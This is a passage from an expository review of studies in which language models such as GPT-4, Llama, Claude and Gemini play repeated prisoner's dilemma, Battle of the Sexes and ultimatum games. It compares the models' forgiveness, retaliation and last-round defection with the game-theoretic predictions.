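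Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's behaviour depended on the prompt. They changed the order and names of the options, expressed the payoffs as points, dollars or coins, added cover stories and explicit goals, and ran longer games. They conclude that GPT-4's reluctance to forgive did not come from any particular feature of the prompt. However, two combinations of names and units, both using coins, led both players to cooperate in more than 10% of rounds, which no other combination did.

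### Was GPT-4 just playing well?

One objection is that GPT-4 had nothing to gain by forgiving. When the last round is known, backward induction leads to defection in every round, and Akata and colleagues themselves note that continual defection is the equilibrium policy in their game.

A player reasoning backwards from round ten would have defected in every round, earning 100 points against the unconditional cooperator. But GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with the unconditional cooperator, earning 80 points, and with a copy of itself. It stopped cooperating only after the other player had defected, so the known ending alone does not explain its behavior.

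GPT-4's continued defection could still be exploitation of an easy target rather than a grudge, since both would produce the same moves. The scripted opponent cooperates from round two onwards whatever GPT-4 does, so defecting earns 10 a round and cooperating earns 8, whether or not the game has a known end. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, so it could exploit such an opponent when given a description. In the ordinary game, a grudge seems the better explanation, because GPT-4 did not exploit the equally easy target in the top row of the table.

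In the 2023 version of their paper, Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player can sometimes make mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round three. They took the idea from research by Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, who found that people forgive more readily when they know that others make errors. The hint gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate in a game of known length, because defection remains the equilibrium even when players make errors. Cooperating again also lowered GPT-4's score, because the opponent would have kept cooperating even if GPT-4 had defected. GPT-4 seems to have treated the first defection as a reason to stop cooperating, and the possibility of a mistake weakened that reason.

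However, the hint was only a sentence in the prompt. The opponent followed the same script as before and did not defect again, so the experiment does not show how GPT-4 would have responded to a partner who kept making mistakes.

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4. Some played the ordinary version, and others played a version that had to predict the person's move first. Having GPT-4 predict moves slightly increased the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, but didn't clearly change how many points people earned in the prisoner's dilemma.

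### Partners who defect at random

In a second study of older models, the models seemed much friendlier. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Each model faced an opponent that cooperated with a fixed probability in each round, whatever the model had done. The researchers varied this probability from 0 to 1 and ran 100 games of 100 rounds at each level. They instructed the model to get as many points as possible in the long run and listed the last ten rounds in the prompt.

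An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time looks much like a well-meaning partner with a 10% error rate, so this is a kind of test with noise. The three models handled it differently:

- Llama 2 almost always defected against opponents that cooperated in up to 40% of rounds, then became much more cooperative as the opponent did.
- GPT-3.5 changed gradually. It still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with mostly hostile opponents, and did not fully cooperate even with one that never defected.
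- Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with any opponent that ever defected, but in nearly all rounds with one that never did.

Fontana and colleagues give slightly different thresholds for the change in behaviour in their abstract and their results. The abstract describes Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 as especially forgiving when the opponent defects in less than 30% of rounds. In the results, the strategy that best fits both models switches from grim trigger to always cooperate once the opponent defects in less than 40% of rounds. Llama 2's curve is steepest where the opponent defects in 30% to 40% of rounds, so it is probably safest to say that it tolerated partners who defected in up to about a third of rounds. GPT-3.5's behaviour changes gradually, which makes it harder to describe with a threshold.

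Grim trigger fit Llama 3's play best at every level of hostility. Against an opponent that defects in 10% of rounds, a grim trigger player would cooperate for about ten rounds on average before defecting for the rest of the game. Llama 3's low cooperation rates are consistent with this.

Forgiveness brings no reward in this experiment, because the opponent plays at random and can't respond to it. Under the standard payoffs, cooperating with a partner who cooperates 80% of the time earns an average of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points a round, while defecting earns 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Llama 2 therefore gave up points by being lenient, despite its instructions. The study shows how much defection a model tolerates, but not whether it can rebuild cooperation with a partner who responds to its moves.

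The human comparison in the paper's title needs some care for the same reason. Fontana and colleagues took their human figures from earlier experiments in which people played one another, so players could gain by forgiving and could lose a partner's cooperation by defecting.

One of their preliminary tests also shows that a model can return to cooperation when its opponent has given it no reason to. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 switched to defection within five to ten rounds. When the prompt contained the whole history, it then drifted back and was cooperating fully after round 50, a change that would not have appeared in a ten-round game. With only the last ten rounds in the prompt, it kept defecting. Fontana and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured positive options and used long prompts poorly.

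### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies found forgiving and unforgiving models, and much of their disagreement comes from which models the researchers emphasised. The first paper focuses on GPT-4, which was unforgiving, but text-davinci-003 forgave the same opponent after one round of retaliation. In the second paper, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were lenient, while Llama 3 played much like GPT-4.

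The opponents also gave the models different evidence. When GPT-4 chose its second move, its partner had defected in the only round so far, whereas a model facing Fontana and colleagues' friendlier opponents usually saw one or two defections among ten recent moves. The same model could tolerate a few defections from a mostly cooperative partner and still refuse to forgive one that defected on its first move.

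The two papers also report different measures. Akata and colleagues describe what followed one particular defection. Fontana and colleagues mainly report cooperation averaged over whole games, and a model can score well on that by rarely retaliating in the first place. They also scored niceness, forgiveness and retaliation separately, and no model matched tit-for-tat in combining all three at any level of hostility.

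### Newer models and two conditional rates

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. The broadest evidence on newer models comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Ten of the games were about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompts followed Akata and colleagues' format, which labels the options with neutral letters, shows the full history of play and states the number of rounds, usually ten. The models could write out their reasoning before choosing.

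Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another, copies of themselves and scripted strategies, with five trials of each combination. Nine larger models played only the scripted strategies, once each. The prisoner's dilemma had 13 scripts, including tit-for-tat, grim trigger and a "suspicious" tit-for-tat that defects on the first move.

Affonso used these games to calculate how often each model cooperated right after the other player cooperated, which he calls reciprocation, and right after the other player defected, which he calls forgiveness. The table gives both rates for nine of the models.

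| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Affonso's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | Strict reciprocator |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | Strict reciprocator |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | Strict reciprocator |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | Grudge-holder |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | Grudge-holder |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | Moderate reciprocator |
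| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% | Weak reciprocator |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | Anti-reciprocator |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | Unconditional defector |

The main text describes four types of model: strict reciprocators, grudge-holders, unconditional defectors and one anti-reciprocator, Llama 3.3 70B. The supplement adds moderate and weak reciprocators. A strict reciprocator cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation and less than 10% after defection. A grudge-holder also cooperates more than 60% of the time after cooperation, but less than 3% after defection. GPT-4.1 cooperates 72.2% of the time after cooperation and 1.5% after defection, which also makes it a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

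Affonso uses "forgiveness" to mean the generosity q from the start of this section. It does not measure whether a model returns to cooperation once its partner has done so. Gemini 3 Flash's near-zero rate therefore cannot show that the model punishes a defection forever, although Affonso suggests this when he compares the grudge-holders to grim trigger.

The reciprocation rate gives some indirect evidence against that reading. A grim trigger player never cooperates again after its partner's first defection, which lowers this rate whenever the partner goes back to cooperating. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 77.5% is high, especially since it always defected in the last of ten rounds. If its partners' cooperative moves were spread evenly over the game, those final defections alone would cap the rate at about 89%. The evidence is still weak, because some of the scripted partners never defect and others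 always do, and grim trigger and tit-for-tat lead to the same moves against both. Distinguishing the two strategies would require the rate at which a model cooperates after its partner has defected and then cooperated.

The two labels also rest on a small difference between the larger models, which played few games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after about 8 of 179 defections and Gemini 3 Pro after about 5 of 181, so only about three decisions separate the strict reciprocator from the grudge-holder. The evidence for a difference between the cheaper models is much stronger. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after about 120 of 2,370 defections, and Gemini 3 Flash after about 6 of 1,875.

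Affonso argues that rates of 4% to 9% prevent a pair from locking into mutual defection after one transgression. That seems too optimistic for games this short. If two players otherwise follow tit-for-tat, the cycle of alternating defections lasts 1/q rounds on average, where q is the rate. That is between 11 and 25 rounds at these rates, so most ten-round games would end before the cycle does. Cooperation would return sooner if the player who defected first accepted the retaliation and kept cooperating.

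None of the 25 models was too generous by the standard of the prisoner's dilemma. Ministral 14B had the highest rate of cooperation after a defection, at 24.1%, which is below the limit of one third. But that limit assumes a player who always rewards cooperation, and many of these models didn't. Under the standard payoffs, a partner facing a player with Claude Opus 4.6's two rates would earn about 0.928 × 3 = 2.78 points a round by always cooperating and about 1 + 4 × 0.045 = 1.18 by always defecting. With GPT-5.3's rates, the partner would earn 1.02 by cooperating and 1.07 by defecting. GPT-5.3 punished defection slightly more reliably than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it so often failed to reward cooperation that its partner had no reason to cooperate. These figures are only illustrations, since both rates are averages over ten different games and many opponents.

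That averaging may also help explain why Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection than after cooperation. If a model cooperates fairly often in a game where its partners mostly defect, and rarely in another where they mostly cooperate, the combined figures would make it look as if it rewarded defection, even if it did so in neither game. Affonso does not publish the two rates separately for each game, so this is a guess. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, which used only the prisoner's dilemma and mostly gave no fixed number of rounds, the same model cooperated far more readily after mutual cooperation than after a betrayal.

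### Why Forgiver won its tournaments

Returning to cooperation quickly worked well in Pal and colleagues' 30 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4 won most of them and finished in the top three in the rest. It played Forgiver in 14 of the 15 versions of the experiment behind the tournaments. In the other, which told the models to "play like a pro", it switched to win-stay, lose-shift.

The baseline strategies show how forgiveness can raise a player's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes defected in round one, and almost always defected again after exploiting a cooperator. A grim trigger player such as GPT-4o responds to this opening by defecting in every later round. Gemini 2.5 Pro still occasionally offers to cooperate. GPT-4o exploits each offer but averages only about 2.2 points a round, less than the 3 it would earn from mutual cooperation. Forgiver also retaliates in round two, but after that mutual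 defection it offers cooperation in round three. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepts with probability 0.42, and both then cooperate for the rest of the game. If Gemini 2.5 Pro refuses, Forgiver retaliates and makes another offer two rounds later. Restoring cooperation takes between two and three offers on average.

Forgiver earns no points in a round when its partner refuses its offer to cooperate, so the policy works only if the partner is reasonably likely to accept. Against a partner that always defects, Forgiver alternates between 0 and 1 point, while grim trigger earns 1 point in every round after the first. The tournaments included few such partners because Pal and colleagues left out the versions with competitive instructions, in which several of the models defected almost all the time.

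The wins also provide little evidence about accidental defections between players who both want to cooperate. Pal and colleagues do not mention accidental moves when describing the tournaments, and two Forgivers would enter the same cycle of retaliation as two tit-for-tat players after one mistake. GPT-5's answers to the two-round prompts suggest a better way to end the cycle, because it was willing to cooperate after its partner had punished it for defecting first. If the player who made the mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating, a tit-for-tat partner returns to cooperation in the next round.

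## Known endings and the length of the game

A player can retaliate or forgive only if there is another round, so choices in the last round can't be punished or rewarded in later play. If players know which round is the last, their choices in it are therefore evidence of why they cooperated earlier.

### Reasoning back from round ten

Suppose that two players know they will play exactly ten rounds with the standard payoffs. Backward induction starts at the end:

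1. In round ten, a defection cannot affect any later round. The choice is the same as in a single-round game, so both players defect.
2. In round nine, both players expect defection in round ten whatever they do now. Only the current payoffs matter, so both defect again.
3. The same reasoning applies to round eight, then round seven, and so on back to round one.

Each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 they could have had. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) gives a formal proof for a related game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to help someone else. If everyone will defect in all later rounds, the donor's future payoff doesn't depend on the current choice. Helping would then only lose the donor c, so the donor keeps the money.

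The early steps of the argument need much weaker assumptions than the later ones. Defecting in round ten is best whatever the other player does. To defect in round nine, you have to expect the other player to defect in round ten. To defect in round eight, you also have to expect the other player to have worked out what you will do in round ten. Defecting in round one requires nine layers of these expectations.

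If a player doubts any of those layers, full backward induction can be a poor choice. Against a grim trigger player who cooperates to the end, the best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points, compared with 14 for defecting from the start. But if the other player also plans to defect in round ten, defecting from round nine earns 30 points instead of 28.

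*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises a further objection to backward induction. The argument implies that neither player will cooperate in round one, so a player who sees the other cooperate then has less reason to trust the argument's predictions for the remaining rounds.

### Why a rational player might cooperate anyway

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson modeled this kind of doubt in their 1982 paper *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*. They showed that a small chance that one player is committed to tit-for-tat can make cooperation rational for most of a long game.

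Grim trigger makes the logic easier to follow. Suppose A is self-interested and believes that B is committed to grim trigger with probability p and self-interested with probability 1 − p. There are n rounds left, and neither player has defected yet.

- If A defects now, it gets at most 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, a total of n + 4. A committed B would never cooperate again, so a self-interested B has no reason to pretend to be committed.
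- If A cooperates until either B defects or the last round arrives, it earns 3(n − 1) + 5 = 3n + 2 against a committed B. The worst a self-interested B can do is defect immediately, which leaves A with n − 1.

Cooperating is therefore certain to be better for A if p(3n + 2) + (1 − p)(n − 1) > n + 4, which simplifies to

p > 5/(2n + 3).

With 100 rounds left, a 2.5% chance that B is committed is enough for A to cooperate, but with ten rounds left the chance must be about 22%. If p is 10%, A should keep cooperating at least until 23 rounds remain, whether the game began with 50 rounds or 5,000. B's continued cooperation gives A no reason to lower its estimate of p. A self-interested B should also cooperate for most of a long game, because defecting would reveal that it isn't committed and end a profitable relationship.

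The formula is cautious because it assumes the worst about a self-interested B. With two rounds left, we can calculate exactly when A should cooperate. A will defect in round ten in any case, so a self-interested B defects in round nine. A therefore expects 1 + 7p from cooperating in round nine and 2 + 4p from defecting, so it should cooperate if p is above 1/3. In the last round, A should defect whatever p is.

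The theory therefore predicts early cooperation, more defection as the end approaches, and defection in the last round by everyone who isn't committed. People behave roughly this way. Affonso cites experiments in which human cooperation declines over the game, typically to 10% to 20% in the final round.

A different theory allows cooperation even in the last round. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) considers players who must apply one rule throughout the game. Such a player cannot follow grim trigger for nine rounds and abandon it in the tenth, because that would mean abandoning it from the start. Full cooperation is then an equilibrium of a game with H rounds if (H − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R). Under the standard payoffs, three rounds are enough. The theory may describe a language model with a fixed disposition better than backward induction does, although it isn't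 about language models.

### Ten rounds with a known end

The five models that Pal and colleagues tested always cooperated with one another in games of "at least 10 rounds". When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game but never earlier. The other four models still cooperated in every round.

Pal and colleagues conclude that none of the models used backward induction. GPT-5 still did well, earning 32 points against each of the other models while its partner earned 27. It would have gained nothing by defecting earlier against a partner that retaliated and had no plan to defect first. GPT-5 may have taken only the first step of backward induction, or it may have judged that its partners would not take the second.

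The other models' choices are harder to explain as strategy, because defecting in the last round is the self-interested choice whatever the partner does. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o always defected in the single-round game, yet both cooperated in the last of ten rounds, where a self-interested player faces the same choice. The obvious difference is the nine rounds of mutual cooperation before it. The models could have been rewarding their partner's loyalty or continuing the pattern in the prompt. Each model made only six last-round decisions, so this finding needs replication.

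Older GPT models also cooperated in last rounds, sometimes because of mistakes in their reasoning. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (Guo, 2023), some explanations for last-round cooperation were based on fairness or the other player's payoff. Others were that defecting might lead the other player to defect too, which is impossible when both choose at the same time. Guo also counted cooperating to avoid the risk of mutual defection as an error, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

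The backward-induction prediction applies only if the model knows when the game will end. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) compared models' play with this prediction for a 15-round game, but the prompts had not told the models when the game would end. Average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15, which looked like a large departure from the prediction. The revised version withdraws the comparison.

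### Last rounds in newer models

Affonso has the most data on last rounds. His prompts numbered each round, so they showed when a game had reached the last one. The table shows how often seven of his 25 models cooperated at four points in ten-round games.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79.2% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
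| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 73.6% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 65.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 57.4% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso distinguishes three types of model. The two Claude Opus models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperate in more than half of last rounds. He thinks they treat cooperation as a "terminal value", pursued for its own sake. Gemini 3 Pro is a strategic exploiter that cooperates while its partner can still punish it and then defects. GPT-5 Nano defects from the start, so we can infer little about its motives from its last round.

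The gap between the first two types is too large to be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 41 of 72 last rounds, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 45% to 68%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in none of 61, so its true rate is probably below 6%. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated slightly more in round ten than in round nine, but the difference is a single decision.

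The types do not follow developers as neatly as the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract attributes 57% last-round cooperation to Anthropic's frontier models, but the rate for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, nearly halved in the last round. Cooperation collapsed almost as completely in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as in Gemini 3 Pro.

### Is cooperation a terminal value?

Affonso supports the label with the models' written reasoning, in which they mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But he adds that the models may not tend to use backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate, and that his design can't rule this out.

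In a ten-round game with a known ending, a self-interested player needs backward induction to justify defecting before the last round, but in round ten it only has to compare the payoffs. A model that cooperates in round ten either has some aim other than its own payoff or isn't treating the round as the last one.

Claude Opus 4.6, at least, does not seem to value cooperation unconditionally, since it rarely cooperated after an opponent defected. Across all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. Those rates alone would produce its 56.9% cooperation rate in round ten if opponents cooperated in about 59% of ninth rounds. That figure is plausible because opponents cooperated in 72% of rounds overall and some of the scripts defect more as a game goes on. The model may therefore have treated the last round like any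 other, rewarding cooperators and punishing defectors. Affonso has published the choices from every round, so readers could check this directly.

If the label is right, a model should also cooperate in a single round with a stranger. But in existing experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always defected in single rounds, although Sonnet 4.5 had been told to maximise its own points. When Pal and colleagues added a similar instruction to their repeated game, Claude Sonnet 4 switched to defecting almost all the time, so if cooperation was a terminal value for that model, one sentence was enough to override it. These experiments did not include Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so the label could still be right for them.

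The comparison to zero is also a problem because Affonso pools the prisoner's dilemma with other games. In one of them, players take units from a shared resource of 100, and everyone gets nothing if they take more than 70 in total. Restraint in that game can be in a player's own interest, even in the last round. Pooling can't explain why Gemini 3 Pro and the Claude Opus models differ, but it makes the 57% figure harder to interpret as a measure of unselfishness.

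The strategic label has better support. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation disappeared in the one round where the opponent could not respond, so most of it probably depended on what the opponent might do next. Affonso compares this with the 1982 theory, in which a player builds a reputation and then exploits it. Reciprocating until the last round and then defecting is a simpler rule that would produce the same moves. It is the best reply to tit-for-tat, one of the scripts, and is consistent with the calculation above, in which a player should still cooperate in round nine if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to be committed.

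Cooperation in the last round therefore can't be explained as an attempt to avoid punishment later in the game. The model may value the partner's payoff, follow a norm of reciprocity, copy earlier moves or have misunderstood the game. These explanations differ in how easily a change of prompt or opponent would end the cooperation, though a partner who wants cooperation up to the end may not care which is true.

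### When the ending is a matter of chance

Most relationships have no announced last round, but cooperation should still be harder to sustain when a relationship is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues repeated their five questions with the chance of the game ending after each round set to 1%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which gives expected lengths of 100, 10, 5 and 2 rounds.

| Model | What changed as the game got shorter | Was its strategy an equilibrium? |
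|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Nothing: Forgiver every time | Never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Nothing: grim trigger every time | Always |
| GPT-4o | No steady trend: between grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift | Yes, except at 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cooperated less in round one and after mutual cooperation | Never |
| GPT-5 | Cooperated less after exploiting its partner and after mutual defection | Never |

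Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 changed their strategies in the direction that theory predicts, but those strategies were not equilibria. Llama 3.3 70B's strategy did not change with the length of the game and was always an equilibrium. Grim trigger remains an equilibrium even at a stopping probability of 50%, which is the limit, so Llama 3.3 70B did not need to adjust.

Claude Sonnet 4 had a reason to react, because constant defection against Forgiver is more tempting when the game is likely to be short. If δ is the probability of another round, constant defection earns an expected total of (5 + δ)/(1 − δ²), compared with 3/(1 − δ) for steady cooperation. With a 1% stopping probability, these totals are about 301 and 300, so defecting gains almost nothing. With a 50% stopping probability, they are about 7.3 and 6, a gain of 22%.

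Mentioning a stopping probability sometimes affected play more than the size of that probability did. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, stopped forgiving as soon as the prompt gave one. GPT-4 reacted even more strongly. Pal and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt gave a stopping probability, however small.

Teo found something similar in Qwen 2.5. The 32-billion-parameter version contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when it had a fixed length. Smaller versions contributed about the same amount in both cases. None of the models worked backwards from a known last round. Teo argues that the largest model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation, and was not calculating what to do in each round.

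In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) used both kinds of ending and copied the procedures of earlier experiments with people. According to Pal and colleagues, Zheng's team found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 used some of the same rules of thumb as people but applied them more rigidly.

### Tournaments with shorter and shorter games

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested the same idea in whole games. They ran seven tournaments with the standard payoffs, in which games had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Most tournaments began with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two language models, and every player played every other. After each of five phases, strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the others lost copies.

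The prompt included the payoffs, the chance of the match ending, the history of the match and an instruction to maximise total score. The model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The models were small or old even at the time. The first two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, later ones used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only the last included Claude 3 Haiku.

Payne and Alloui-Cros describe each model by a "strategic fingerprint", which is how often it cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. The table gives these rates and the overall cooperation rate for the two later models.

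| Model | Chance of ending | Overall cooperation | After both cooperated | After model cooperated, other defected | After model defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 3.4% | 20.2% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25% | 76.8% | 98.1% | 1.7% | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 87.6% | 99.2% | 15.5% | 33.3% | 8.9% |
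| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 18.5% | 55.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 95.7% | 100% | 16.7% | No cases | No cases |

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped cooperating when theory predicts that cooperation will break down. A 25% chance of ending after each round gives a continuation probability (δ) of 0.75, which is high enough for either grim trigger or tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. A 75% chance gives a δ of 0.25, which is too low for either. In the 75% tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash grew from 2 copies to 16 of the 24 players, and GPT-4o mini was extinct by the third phase.

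GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose to 95.7% in the shorter games, but it seems to have kept retaliating. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the rise as a collapse into unconditional cooperation, yet when the other player exploited GPT-4o mini and the match continued, it retaliated in five cases out of six, about as often as in the longer games. Three-quarters of matches ended after one round, so most of its decisions were opening moves. A player that always opens with cooperation and then retaliates will show a higher cooperation rate in shorter games without changing its strategy. GPT-4o mini's mistake was to keep opening with cooperation when so few future rounds were likely.

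The fingerprints also depend on the opponents. In the last tournament, where each round had a 10% chance of being the final one, the three language models faced only one another, a program that estimated its opponent's strategy, and a program that moved at random. GPT-4o mini cooperated after 47.3% of betrayals there, compared with 15.5% in the earlier tournament with the same expected match length. Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving, at 62.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least, at 9.1%. The two models that had played before ranked in the same order as they had earlier, but their rates were not fixed traits. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so chance could have affected which players survived.

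Gemini 2.5 Flash's written reasoning gives some evidence that it was responding to the expected length itself. In the sample that Payne and Alloui-Cros analysed from the 75% tournament, the model mentioned the length of the game in 146 of 148 explanations and cooperated in only one of those 146 cases. In that case, it had miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33, and four rounds would have been a good reason to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the error as a sign that the reasoning determined the choice, which is plausible, though it is only one example.

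Gemini models responded to the chance that the game would end in both this study and that of Pal and colleagues, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed no consistent decline in cooperation. The agreement is notable because the prompts were so different. One asked for a single letter in an unnamed game, and the other named the prisoner's dilemma and asked for reasons. The finding that the length of the game did not affect Claude Sonnet 4 cannot be checked in the same way, because Payne and Alloui-Cros tested a Claude model at only one stopping probability.

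## Holding out and giving way in coordination and ultimatum games

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But many real dealings allow several agreements that would benefit both sides, and each side prefers a different one. For example, a seller and a buyer may both gain from any price between 90 and 110. If the buyer is sure that the seller will refuse anything below 110, the buyer's best reply is to pay 110. A reputation for stubbornness is therefore worth money, as long as the other side believes it and gives way. If both hold out, they make no deal and lose what each would have gained from one.

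Repetition lets a player build such a reputation, by turning down early deals that were worth taking in the hope of better ones later.

### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

In the traditional story behind the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, in the same ten-round format as their prisoner's dilemma:

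| | Player 2 chooses football | Player 2 chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses football** | 10 for player 1, 7 for player 2 | 0 for both |
| **Player 1 chooses ballet** | 0 for both | 7 for player 1, 10 for player 2 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. If player 1 always chooses football, player 2 earns 7 a round by giving way and nothing by resisting. Taking turns gives each player an average of 8.5, and earlier research cited by Akata and colleagues found that people who play this game repeatedly often settle on it. A pair with no convention does much worse. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17. They match in 48% of rounds and average about 4.1 points each, so even a player who always gives way earns more.

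The older model GPT-4 did not learn to take turns. Akata and colleagues scripted a partner that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in all ten rounds, so the two matched in only five. GPT-4 earned 50 points and its partner 35, but each would have earned 85 if GPT-4 had alternated too.

Holding out would have made sense if the partner had been likely to give up. GPT-4 lost 7 points each time it refused the partner's turn, and would have gained 3 for each later turn the partner surrendered. The partner's turns came in rounds two, four, six, eight and ten. Refusing in round two could have gained more than it lost, because the four later turns were worth up to 12 points in total. After round six, only two of the partner's turns remained, so refusing in that round could gain at most 6 points and would lose 7 if the partner kept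 to its pattern. Refusing in the second half of the game therefore can't have been a sound way for GPT-4 to win better terms.

Akata and colleagues reworded the prompt, as they had for the prisoner's dilemma, but GPT-4 still did not alternate. When they gradually shifted the payoffs to favour the other option, GPT-4 switched to always choosing that one.

GPT-4 could recognise the pattern but didn't use it when choosing its own move. When asked to predict its partner's next move, it was right from round five onwards, or from round three when it was shown the same game as an outside observer.

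### Predicting the partner's move first

Akata and colleagues then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before making its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 started taking turns in round five. The table shows in how many rounds out of ten both players made the same choice, based on the rates in the published paper.

| GPT-4's favourite | Partner | Ordinary prompt | Predicting first |
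|---|---|---|---|
| Football | Alternates | 5 | 8 |
| Football | Always chooses ballet | 6 | 9 |
| Ballet | Alternates | 5 | 3 |
| Ballet | Always chooses football | 0 | 10 |

Predicting first helped in three of the four cases. In the third row, it made coordination worse, which the paper's discussion does not mention. All the rates are multiples of 10%, so each probably comes from a single game, and one unusual game could explain the exception.

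The predicting version coordinated better, but it also gave way more often to a stubborn partner. When ordinary GPT-4 preferred football and played the predicting version, it chose football every time and its partner always followed. Ordinary GPT-4 earned 100 points and the predicting version earned 70. With the roles reversed, the predicting version gave way in nine of ten rounds. A model that predicts its partner's move and chooses the best reply for the current round avoids deadlock, but it gives the partner a reason to be stubborn. To get a fair share, it would have to accept some rounds with no points to change what the partner does next.

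Ordinary GPT-4 did not hold out consistently either. It never gave way to a partner that always chose football, which left both with nothing, but it gave way in six of ten rounds to a partner that always chose ballet. The two situations are symmetric, so a player with a stable bargaining policy would have treated them alike.

The 195 people who played the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4 also played the Battle of the Sexes. They scored an average of about 0.74 points a round more against the version that predicted first (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15), and the two sides coordinated more often. They were also more likely to think this version was human, having been told that the opponent could be a person or an artificial agent. These are only the people's scores, so they don't show how the extra points were split between person and model.

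Newer models have played the same game, but the published results do not show whether they take turns. Affonso used the same payoffs, with scripted partners that either always chose one option or alternated. He reports a single coordination rate for each of his 25 models, from 62% to 85%, which combines the Battle of the Sexes with other games. One of those is matching pennies, in which one player wins by matching and the other by not matching, so a high rate in that game doesn't mean the pair cooperated. A coordination rate for the Battle of the Sexes alone would still not show who gave way.

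### Rejecting an offer to get a better one

Giving way is easier to measure in the ultimatum game, because each offer is a number. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In a single round, a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer the smallest amount possible.

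Suppose instead that the same pair divides 10 points in every round, and the proposer keeps offering 2. The responder expects 2/(1 − δ) from always accepting. If the responder rejects once and the proposer then offers 4 for ever, the responder expects

0 + 4δ + 4δ² + … = 4δ/(1 − δ).

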